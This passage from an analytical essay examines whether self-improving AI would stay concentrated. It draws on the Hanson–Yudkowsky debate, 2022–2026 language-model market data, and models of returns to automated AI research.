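Amdahl's law also shows why a tool can be essential without driving the growth. Yudkowsky guessed that if Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, the next doubling of chip performance would take 19 months instead of 18, and that computers from ten years in the future would cut it only to 17. His estimate for the old computers is probably much too low. If computers do 10 of the 100 days of work on a chip, making them a hundred times slower stretches the work to 1,090 days, while making them a hundred times faster saves fewer than 10.

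This limit does not by itself stop a leading AI firm from pulling further ahead. The LessWrong thread of September 2010, in which two commenters argued over Google and Windows, left open whether a firm that has automated nine tenths of its research pulls away from one that has automated eight tenths. If the automated part is instant for both, the first firm does ten years' worth of its old research in a year and the second does five, so the gap widens even though people still limit both firms. Copying could close the gap, and the follower could also hire more people for the slow step if several can work on it at once.

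### When no human step is left

Amdahl's law sets no limit if p is 1 and the speed of the tool keeps rising. Yudkowsky illustrated this with an example he called unrealistic, in which chip designers are software running on the chips they design. Computers double in speed after the first 18 months. The designers then think twice as fast, so their next 18 months of work take 9 calendar months, and the following doubling takes 4.5. The total never exceeds 36 months, however many doublings there are.

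In the continuous version, y is the time the designers have experienced, t is calendar time, and their speed grows exponentially with y. With suitable units,

dy/dt = e^y, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

where C is a constant. As t approaches C, y goes to infinity. No real computer can do infinite work in a finite time, so something must eventually slow the process. Yudkowsky considered a ten-year stall in chip technology, but at a hundred times human speed the designers would get through those ten years in about five weeks.

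Hanson objected that the model left out the usual ingredients of even the simplest theories of economic growth. He also compared minds to cities, which work well because people have got thousands of details right, so nobody could make one vastly better with a single new theory. This is a good argument against a leap from one insight, but a weaker one against a system that can work through thousands of details by itself, much faster than people could.

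NLS and compilers can't settle this disagreement, because people did the inventing in both. They are better evidence about AI that assists researchers, and they suggest that such assistance can be valuable for decades without leading to explosive progress. Eurisko is slightly more relevant, since it revised its own rules while running unattended overnight. Its gains still shrank, so removing the person isn't enough if each improvement makes the next one harder to find. But Eurisko was far less capable than Lenat, the person it would have had to replace, so its failure is weak evidence about a system that can do research as well as he could.

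Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what would happen in between. Yudkowsky expected a self-improvement loop without people either to die out, as Eurisko's did, or to explode, because steady progress would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. That seems too strong, because the ten days in the example above could also be the time needed to run a laboratory experiment or build a chip factory, and a fixed delay like that would keep the loop at a steady pace even with no human in it.

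None of these tools shows how long rivals would need to catch up with a strong self-improvement loop that its owner kept secret, as UberTool's plan required. Engelbart demonstrated NLS to his whole profession, Lenat published papers about Eurisko, and anyone can download GCC.

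## The language-model market from 2022 to 2026

The firms that build the leading language models mostly keep their methods secret, unlike Engelbart and Lenat, so their market is a better test of how fast rivals can catch up with a leader that tries to stay ahead. A language model is a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can then answer questions, write software and work through long tasks. OpenAI began selling access to one in 2020 and opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022.

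A firm in this market can have the best model, the most customers or the most computing power. Having the most customers is weak evidence that a firm has the best model, so each kind of lead needs its own measure.

### Seventeen leading models in 28 months

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, from its release in March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it at the end of February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026. They led for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

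The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the lead as changing hands 17 times. That count is of models, and several of the new leaders replaced an older model from the same firm. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 took over, so OpenAI led for more than six consecutive months. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ended that run in March 2025. OpenAI retook the lead about three weeks later with o3 and, by Epoch's scores, kept it through three more models until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. OpenAI therefore led for all but about three weeks of this 14-month period.

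Some of the changes are also too small to mean much, because Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a new leader. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161 points, one more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch recalculates the index when it adds benchmarks, and a slightly later version has GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Fable 5 at 161.0. The margin of error on each score is several points, so the index can't show which model was better.

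The race was still close in November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and the next day it ranked first among 74 models on another index, run by Artificial Analysis, according to TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). A week after that ranking, OpenAI released its next flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### How far behind the other firms are

Distribution depends on how many parties have systems near the best. A count of leaders doesn't show this, so the table uses Epoch AI's scores from mid-2026. Its last column converts each gap to the top score into time, based on Epoch AI's finding that the top score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024.

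| Maker | Best model | Score | Months behind the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | Less than 1 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 7 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 7 |

Two firms were level, and at least four more were within about seven months of them. Google had led the index in December 2025, so a firm's position can change a lot in half a year.

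The last two firms in the table are Chinese. Epoch AI found that every model to lead the index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

GLM-5.2 is also an open-weight model, meaning its maker publishes the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone with enough computing power can run and modify it. Open-weight models are a useful measure of the lag because a technology that anyone can download is very hard for one party to control. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones.

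Epoch calculated this for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026:

1. It took the open-weight model with the highest score on that day.
2. It looked back through the models that had led the index and found the most recent date on which the leader was not clearly better than that open-weight model.
3. It counted the days since then.

"Not clearly better" is a generous standard. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results and counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points, or seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

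The measured gap between open and closed models depends as much on the choice of tests as on the method. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4, a closed model only 3.4 months older, on the Artificial Analysis index. On Epoch's index, GLM-5.2 scored slightly below Gemini 3 Pro, which was seven months older, and well below GPT-5.4.

Epoch suspects that its estimate is too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private. This may be because their makers work harder to raise scores on the public ones. *Open-weight models*, a list of Epoch's findings, gives the example of a test that required models to reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind.

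A lag of four to seven months is much shorter than the one to two years that rivals usually needed to catch up in computer chess, but it hasn't been shrinking. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", because by the time an open model can do a task, the best closed models can do more valuable ones that people will pay for. It predicts that open models will stay closest in programming, where public code to learn from is plentiful and a computer can check whether an answer works.

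### How followers catch up

Until about 2022, developers trying to catch up could read how the leaders built their models. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI described GPT-3 in detail in 2020. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, its training data and most of its methods.

Secrecy has delayed rivals by only months. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first of its o1 models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and hid most of that working from users. In January 2025 the Chinese firm DeepSeek released R1, which also works through problems at length. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1 matched o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek also published its method and the model's weights, so every other firm could use them. Even without the details,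 knowing that an idea works probably saves followers a lot of time.

Followers can also learn from a leader's product. In distillation, a firm sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Its model gains much of the stronger model's skill without the firm having to repeat the experiments that produced it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. If the accusation is right, the firms had to break Anthropic's rules to collect the exchanges, but they were able to because Anthropic sells the public access to its models.

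Other methods spread when researchers change employers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and its Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's lead three years later. Meta had fallen behind by the spring of 2025. That summer it set up a new laboratory and hired researchers from its rivals, reportedly offering some of them more than $100 million. The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored about the same on Epoch's index as GPT-5.2 Pro, which was four months older. So a very rich firm could buy its way back to within a few months of the leading models in less than a year.

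Followers need less computing power than leaders did to reach the same level. Epoch estimates that training GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 66 trillion trillion arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached almost the same score in April 2026 with about 10 trillion trillion, or a seventh as many. The GPT-5 figure is speculative, and neither figure includes the experiments before the final training run. But one would expect a large saving when the follower can learn from the leader's results and use better methods and data.

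Each of these routes depends on something the leader does. The leader can stop publishing, and it can end distillation by refusing to sell its best model. Keeping its staff is harder, at least while humans do much of the research.

### Customers and revenue

A firm can lose first place on the index with little effect on its sales. The figures below are from the end of 2025 and early 2026. Annualized revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a firm growing this quickly it is much higher than the revenue of the past year.

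| Firm | Users | Annualized revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 800 million a week (October 2025) | Over $20 billion (end of 2025) | Confirmed by the firm |
| Anthropic | No comparable figure | About $9 billion (end of 2025) | Press reports |
| Anthropic | No comparable figure | $14 billion (February 2026) | Confirmed by the firm |
| Google | 650 million a month in the Gemini app (October 2025) | Not reported separately from its other products | Confirmed by the firm |

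At the start of 2025, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $1 billion and OpenAI's was about six times as much. By the end of the year, OpenAI's was only a little more than twice Anthropic's, although no Anthropic model had led Epoch's index in that time. Anthropic sold mainly to businesses, many of which wanted its models for programming. Epoch's index averages results across 50 benchmarks, so it can miss a model's strength in the one task that customers pay for.

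ChatGPT still had the most users three years after it launched. This looks better for pioneers than the history of search engines does, but it is too early to tell whether the lead will last. In the product categories Golder and Tellis studied, the typical post-war pioneer led for five years.

Programmers can switch between models easily. Their software sends text to the model over the internet and gets text back, so switching may take only changing a few lines of code and some testing. Large cloud companies also sell models from several firms. TrustList notes that customers can buy Fable 5.2 from Google, which makes Gemini, and from Microsoft, which owns a large stake in OpenAI.

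Prices suggest that the firms know their leads are not secure. The firms charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) set the price of Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version. Eight days later, OpenAI charged the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026). A job that reads 100,000 tokens and writes 10,000 therefore costs $1.20 with either model, down from $1.50 with the previous version of Fable. Similar costs could also explain the matching prices, but a firm with a secure lead would have little reason to cut its price by a fifth.

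OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also advertises lower costs, because the new models need fewer tokens for the same task. OpenAI says that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost. If rivals can match such improvements within months, customers get most of the benefit.

Few businesses switch suppliers, even though they can. In its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*, the investment firm Menlo Ventures found that only 11% of the businesses it surveyed had changed suppliers in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Yet OpenAI's share of businesses' use of these models fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% by mid-2025, and Anthropic's rose to 32%. Shares can change this much with little switching when a market is growing fast, because new customers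 and new projects can go to a different supplier while existing ones stay where they are. Menlo owns part of Anthropic, so its figures call for some caution.

Ordinary users have more reason to stay with one chatbot. A chatbot that remembers past conversations is more useful than one that doesn't, and many people never try another, just as most people in the search experiment hadn't tried Bing. This lock-in is still weaker than the kind that protected Windows, because a person can use two chatbots on the same day.

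### Chips, data centres and capital

The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argued in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that competition between language models was fierce but might not last. Developing a model costs far more than serving each extra customer, so a firm with more customers can charge each of them less. If a model costs $1 billion to develop and each customer costs $50 a year to serve, a firm with 10 million customers can break even in a year by charging $150. A firm with 1 million customers has to charge $1,050. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply everybody more cheaply than two or more could.

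Korinek and Vipra also pointed to economies of scope. One general model can write contracts, translate and program, so its maker spreads the cost over many markets that different firms used to serve. They worried that the market could tip, meaning that a firm with more customers would earn more, build a better model and attract still more customers. They also worried about vertical integration, in which one company owns several stages of production and can favour its own business at each.

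The market hadn't tipped to a single firm by the end of 2026. Investors kept funding rival models, and the best model usually lost first place within a few months, which left its maker little time to earn back the cost before customers expected something better. Cheap imitation also helps small firms, as DeepSeek showed. But economies of scale become stronger if the cost of a new leading model keeps rising, and only firms with enormous capital can now try to build one. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made every model that has led Epoch's index.

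The supply of chips is more concentrated than the supply of models. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train language models, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Google is partly independent of Nvidia because it designs its own AI chips, which Anthropic also uses.

Cloud companies have bought stakes in the language-model developers that need their data centres. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025, and Google and Amazon have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years.

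More money doesn't necessarily produce a better model. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch speculatively estimates that training it took 500 trillion trillion operations, more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5, which came out a month later. Grok 4 scored 147, and GPT-5 scored 150. Still, xAI was only two years old, and its capital and chips had been enough to match OpenAI's o3, released three months before Grok 4.

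Inputs matter more than customers to the winner-take-all claim, because even a laboratory that used its best AI only for research would need chips and electricity. Anyone who controlled enough of that supply could slow the laboratory down or speed it up. A concentrated chip supply could therefore lead to a concentrated outcome, but it also gives governments and suppliers a way to prevent one.

### Models that the public can't use

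Public rankings cover models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI acknowledges that the leading laboratories sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, business or competitive reasons, and that its estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind may therefore be too low.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find security flaws in software without human help. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing had already been using it to find and fix flaws before any public release. OpenAI's models led Epoch's index throughout that month, so anyone relying on the index would have thought OpenAI was ahead, whatever Anthropic had in private.

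Mythos may have had visible effects while access to it was still restricted. Epoch counted about 1,500 serious flaws that 21 large organizations disclosed in June 2026, more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before Mythos. The timing is consistent with such an effect, but the count doesn't show how many of the flaws Mythos found.

Anthropic's November release is a milder example. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but safeguards limit what Fable will do in cybersecurity and biology, and only organizations that Anthropic approves can use Mythos. Fable's public scores are therefore a fair guide to the underlying model's abilities in most subjects, but not in cybersecurity and biology, where a lead could be most dangerous. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that government directives had also forced Anthropic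 to withdraw earlier Fable and Mythos models.

At 14 points a year, a model held back for three months could be 3.5 points ahead of the one its maker is selling. That is more than many of the gaps between successive leaders of the index. But if every firm holds its best model back for three months, the gaps between firms stay the same. The rankings understate a lead only when the leader holds back more than its rivals do, and outsiders can't measure how much each firm holds back.

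Restricting a model also slows followers, because they need access to the model to distill it. The lags of 2024 to 2026 come mostly from a period when firms sold their best models within months of finishing them. If that changes, those lags could be a poor guide to later ones.

### A scorecard for Hanson and Yudkowsky

The growth of this market has also tested some of the claims Hanson and Yudkowsky made in their debate. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 LessWrong post, searched the 700-page collected debate for predictions on which strong evidence had since emerged. It judged each prediction mainly by whether the next 15 years would have surprised someone who believed Hanson in 2008 more than someone who believed Yudkowsky.

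Five predictions were fairly easy to judge. The table puts each in the form that Yudkowsky supported.

| Yudkowsky's prediction | Who did better |
|---|---|
| Lenat's database Cyc was not a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky |
| AI would come before software copies of human brains | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| AI systems would find it hard to exchange what they had learned | Hanson |
| Improvements to one AI project would not help others much | Hanson |
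| Algorithms would matter much more than computing power | Hanson |

Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a human's. According to the post, progress after 2012 depended heavily on computing power, and the amount used in the largest training runs doubled every six months between 2012 and 2020.

Other predictions were harder to judge. Yudkowsky thought a good design could do without most of what humanity had written down, and AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games, which supported his view. But language models learn from a large share of all human writing, which is closer to what Hanson expected. Yudkowsky later claimed credit for predicting that simple designs would work across many subjects, but the post found no clear statement of this in the debate. The post leaned towards Hanson's view that progress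 would come from many small insights rather than a few big ones.

The post concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, though weighting the predictions differently could put the two about even or Hanson far ahead. It also cited the result as support for Hanson's advice to rely on categories that had already produced good predictions elsewhere.

Several readers disagreed. One would have scored the prediction about exchanging knowledge in Yudkowsky's favor, because laboratories usually train each new model from scratch and can transfer knowledge between language models only by training one on another's answers. Others cited experiments that combined models by averaging their weights, but these worked mostly when the models had started from the same training run.

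This objection is right about how AI systems share knowledge, except for distillation, which turned out to be important. Distillation means training on a rival's answers, and it is one of the ways followers have stayed within months of the leader. Whether knowledge passes directly between two machines or through a firm's engineers hardly affects who will hold AI, as long as it arrives quickly.

Another reader thought the post had been too kind to Hanson. The reader argued that Hanson admired Cyc because he believed intelligence needs a great many separately built parts, and that if he were right, one simple design trained on a huge amount of text should not have worked nearly as well as it did. This is a fair criticism of his picture of AI, but it does less to weaken his forecast that firms would settle on similar designs and learn from each other, which is the part relevant to who will hold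 self-improving AI.

The strongest objection was that the decisive period hadn't arrived. Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay with one project when an AI was rewriting itself, provided that projects' designs still differed as much as they did in 2008. No AI was rewriting itself in that way in 2023, so the evidence up to then couldn't refute the forecast. But the condition has failed, since nearly every leading laboratory now uses some form of the transformer. An improvement discovered by one laboratory's AI would probably work in another's model, if the other laboratory found out about it.

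One reader remarked that if people still argue about who was right after the evidence is in, the original statements may have been too vague to count as forecasts. Their score should therefore carry much less weight than direct measurements of how quickly rivals catch up.

### The market and the five questions

People still direct the improvement of language models, with growing help from the models themselves. Rivals can hire those people, and they do.

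Further gains seem to be getting more expensive. The top score on Epoch's index has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, while the firms' spending on chips and data centres has grown much faster. A head start matters less over time under these conditions, as it did in chess. But the index, like Elo ratings, has no natural unit, so a steady rise in points could correspond to an accelerating rise in what the models can do in practice.

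The best open-weight models lag the leader by four to seven months, and the gap between the two leading firms is smaller. The top score rises by roughly 5 to 8 points in four to seven months, so the followers' models are clearly worse than the leader's but still far better than anything that existed a year earlier. If research became ten times faster and the lag stayed at six months, the lag would equal five years of progress at today's pace.

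Many people stick with one chatbot out of habit, and businesses often stay with a supplier they know, but this has not stopped Anthropic from gaining on OpenAI in revenue.

Language models differ from the software in all the older cases because they could give their owners power outside the market. A model that finds security flaws by itself could help its owner break into a rival's computers, which a search engine or a chess program can't do. Anthropic's partners used Mythos to repair software, and Anthropic complied when governments told it to withdraw its models, so in 2026 the leading firms were still answerable to the state.

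## Whether automated AI research breaks the analogy

Rivals have stayed within months of the leading language models while people have done most of the research. In the 2010 thread, the critic expected a leader to pull away once its product improved itself, because no rival could hire that product away. The defender expected everyone to speed up together. Either could be right, depending on how sharply the leader's growth accelerates and how long a follower needs to copy the leader.

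### When a small lead stays small

Suppose the leader's capability doubles every four months and a follower stays exactly three months behind. In three months the leader completes three quarters of a doubling, so it is always 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, times as capable as the follower, while both grow eightfold every year.

Now suppose each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as it did for Yudkowsky's imaginary chip designers who ran on their own chips. The doublings crowd together towards some date T. If t is the current date, capability is proportional to

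1 / (T − t)

With time in months, the follower's capability is 1 / (T − t + 3), and the leader is ahead by a factor of

1 + 3 / (T − t)

The leader's advantage is a factor of 1.25 a year before T, 2 with three months left, 4 with one month left and 31 with a tenth of a month left, even though the follower is never more than three months behind. A year before T, the advantage is even smaller than it would be under steady doubling, so a close race today is poor evidence that it will stay close.

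Spillover can limit the lead, but only if copying speeds up along with everything else. To keep the leader just 1.25 times ahead, the lag has to stay at a quarter of the time left. That means a lag of three months when a year remains, about a week when one month remains, and about 18 hours when three days remain.

| Months before T | Steady doubling, lag of 3 months | Accelerating growth, lag of 3 months | Accelerating growth, lag of a quarter of the time left |
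|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.7 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 4 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 31 | 1.25 |

Hiring can't speed up that much, because a researcher who changes jobs still has to give notice and learn how the new firm works. Stealing the leader's model could be fast enough. A follower that stole it would close the whole software gap that day, but would also need chips to stay level. Suppose the follower steals the model with one month left and has half the leader's computing power, so it does research half as fast. The leader would be 5.5 times ahead again 27 days later.

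Now suppose capability can't exceed the level the leader reaches a tenth of a month before T. The leader stops there, 31 times ahead, while the follower keeps improving. The lead falls to 21 times after one month and 11 times after two, and the follower catches up after three. So a high ceiling does little to reduce the largest lead, but it lets the follower catch up within the length of its original lag.

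### Returns to software research

Whether growth accelerates depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the supply of chips stayed fixed.

In their example, one AI system writes a paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two systems. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after it 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if the pattern continues, all later doublings happen within 8 months of the start. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the number of AI systems doubles each time,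 so progress accelerates as long as each doubling needs less than twice as much work as the last.

Eth and Davidson sum this up as r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. Software doubles when the same chips can run twice as many copies of the AI, or when its ability improves by an amount worth as much to research. After full automation, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Each therefore takes as long as the last at r = 1, twice as long at r = 0.5, and about 0.7 times as long at r = 2. The curve 1 / (T − t) is the extreme case in which ideas never get harder to find and r is infinite.

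We can now calculate the lead for more realistic values. In the table below, both firms double every four months until they automate their research. Full automation cuts the next doubling to one month, an illustrative figure from Eth and Davidson. The follower has as many chips as the leader, copies nothing, and is three months behind, so it automates three months later.

| r | Lead when the leader automates | 3 months later | 6 months later | 12 months later |
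|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 4 | 1.75 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1.2 | 1.7 | 11 | 55 | No limit |
| 2 | 1.7 | 68 | No limit | No limit |

"No limit" means that the leader's growth in the formula has become infinite, after about nine months at r = 1.2 and about three and a half months at r = 2. A real leader's growth would reach a ceiling before then.

Automation temporarily speeds up the leader even when r is below 1. At r = 0.5, the lead more than doubles in three months, then shrinks to less than its starting size after the follower automates too. An observer in the third month could easily conclude that the leader was pulling ahead permanently.

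### Forethought's estimates of r

Nobody has to wait for automation to estimate r, because the same number describes research by people. It is roughly the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of the effort that went into it. Eth and Davidson collected these estimates, of which all but the last come from Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method for planning problems | 1.1 |
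| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (trial and error), by how much data it needs | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The estimate for image recognition, which ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, is the most relevant to modern AI. Epoch AI measured effort by counting the people publishing in the field, which misses any change in how skilled or well equipped they were. Eth and Davidson calculated the estimate for algorithms in general themselves by dividing a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. They advise particular caution about this estimate.

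For computer hardware, they cite values of r of about 5 to 7, which they think are somewhat too high. A high r leads to runaway growth only when the product also does the research that improves it. Hardware never had runaway growth because faster chips didn't do the research that produced the next chips.

They adjusted these figures twice to reach a best guess for AI software. First they raised the estimates to between 1 and 4, because measures of efficiency miss gains in ability and gains from techniques applied after training. Then they lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more chips every year and the automated researchers in this scenario would not. They were reluctant to give a probability, but put the chance of a software intelligence explosion under those conditions at 30% to 60% if people don't intervene.

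Both adjustments are judgements, and each is about as large as the difference between fizzling and exploding. In the table of leads, a range of 0.5 to 2 spans outcomes from a lead of 1.3 after a year to a lead without limit. The estimates therefore can't settle the dispute, but they make it hard to dismiss the critic's scenario as far-fetched.

Eth and Davidson also doubt that the ceiling is close. Common estimates put the brain at about 10^15 operations a second, so a person uses about 10^24 operations in thirty years of growing up and learning a profession. The largest training runs in early 2025 used nearly 10^26. If both figures are roughly right, AI training could become a hundred times more efficient before it matched human learning.

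### Chips, experiments and training time

Most sceptics of a software explosion argue that computing power would limit it. An AI laboratory learns by running experiments, and a thousand extra researchers would help little if they were all waiting for the same chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and 10% into final training runs.

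Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also run small experiments and extrapolate. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Tireless AI researchers could catch bugs before a run starts and stop the run once its result is clear. Some methods, such as better prompts or tools for an existing model, need few chips. But Eth and Davidson concede that much of the gain could be lost if useful experiments have to get larger as the best systems improve.

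The history of algorithms gives the sceptics some support. According to research that Cunningham and colleagues cite, improvements in algorithms have been worth about 2.5 times a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5 times a year at small scale. Many good ideas may therefore pay off only when somebody has the computing power to exploit them. In an extreme version of this, capability C depends on the quality of algorithms A and on training compute T (computing power here, and not the date T) like this:

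C = min(A, T) × T

If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, because there isn't enough computing power to use the better algorithms. Doubling T to 20 then raises capability to 400. Under this rule, even brilliant AI researchers could not raise capability further until their laboratory got more chips.

Nobody knows how close reality is to that extreme. Two economists used changes in the relative price of researchers and chips to try to estimate how well extra researchers can make up for missing chips, but Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive.

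Training also takes time. If the first run after automation takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, they fit into 8 months. But a laboratory has to use part of each efficiency gain to shorten runs, which leaves less for making the system more capable. Some experiments also have to run in sequence, because the next one depends on the result of the last. Phil Trammell, one of Cunningham's co-authors, argued in a report for Epoch AI that this could delay an explosion even after full automation, according to the reference list of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026).

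All of these limits give followers more time to benefit from spillover, but they don't guarantee a market with many holders. If chips limit research, the firm with the most chips leads, and one very rich firm could buy most of them. The history of software markets is a better guide in that case than if AI software improves itself at a runaway pace, but so is the history of industries in which only the largest firms can afford to compete.

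### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and his eight co-authors, all economists, also asked whether AI already speeds up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating with no additional people or chips. They multiply three numbers, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1:

1. The return to research, which is r again. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, and they assume that research effort has tripled each year too, so they set this at 1.
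2. The gain in research effort from one more point of AI capability, measured on Epoch AI's index. They have almost no direct evidence for this number.
3. The gain in capability from better algorithms, which they put at 6.5. Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms raises a model's score by about 4.5 points.

The product reaches 1 if the missing number is 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the new model had made its research about 15% more productive.

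They then roughly estimated the actual number. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies couldn't show that AI helped programmers. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, the engineers would have become more than nine times as productive.

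Even 9% is probably too high, since people tend to overrate how much a tool helps them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess that the multiplier is about 1.55, or less than 3% a point. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, argued that coding agents alone give a multiplier above 2, because Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Some of his METR colleagues disagreed. A multiplier of 2 over 16 points is still only about 4% a point.

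But these are all averages, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. If one of the two doublings in the fourfold gain came in the last four points, each of those points was worth 19%, which is above the threshold. Two of them, writing for METR (2026) about an earlier version of the paper, called its calibration "very loose". They didn't find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming, and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

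Acceleration could also be real but limited to certain tasks. AI might get much better at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making a program run faster, without getting better at choosing what to study. These gains can run out. If a chip already works at 50% of its maximum efficiency, for instance, better software can at most double its output.

### How much AI research AI does

Anthropic published the first regular measurements of the automation of AI research in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index based on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

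Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. AI either led or collaborated closely with people on more than 90% of the work, but did none at AL5. Anthropic acknowledges that laboratories have no standard way to measure this and that the method risks using AI to judge work that AI produced, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

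Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If the 26% of the work that Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. At Anthropic, human review of Claude's code soon became the slowest step, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Tests of AI working on its own have given mixed results. METR based one test on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The participants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of work. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a version from March 2026, and The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. This result fits *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), which compares an AI agent to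 an orchard robot that can pick only the low fruit. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite a test of deciding what to do next in AI research, in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025.

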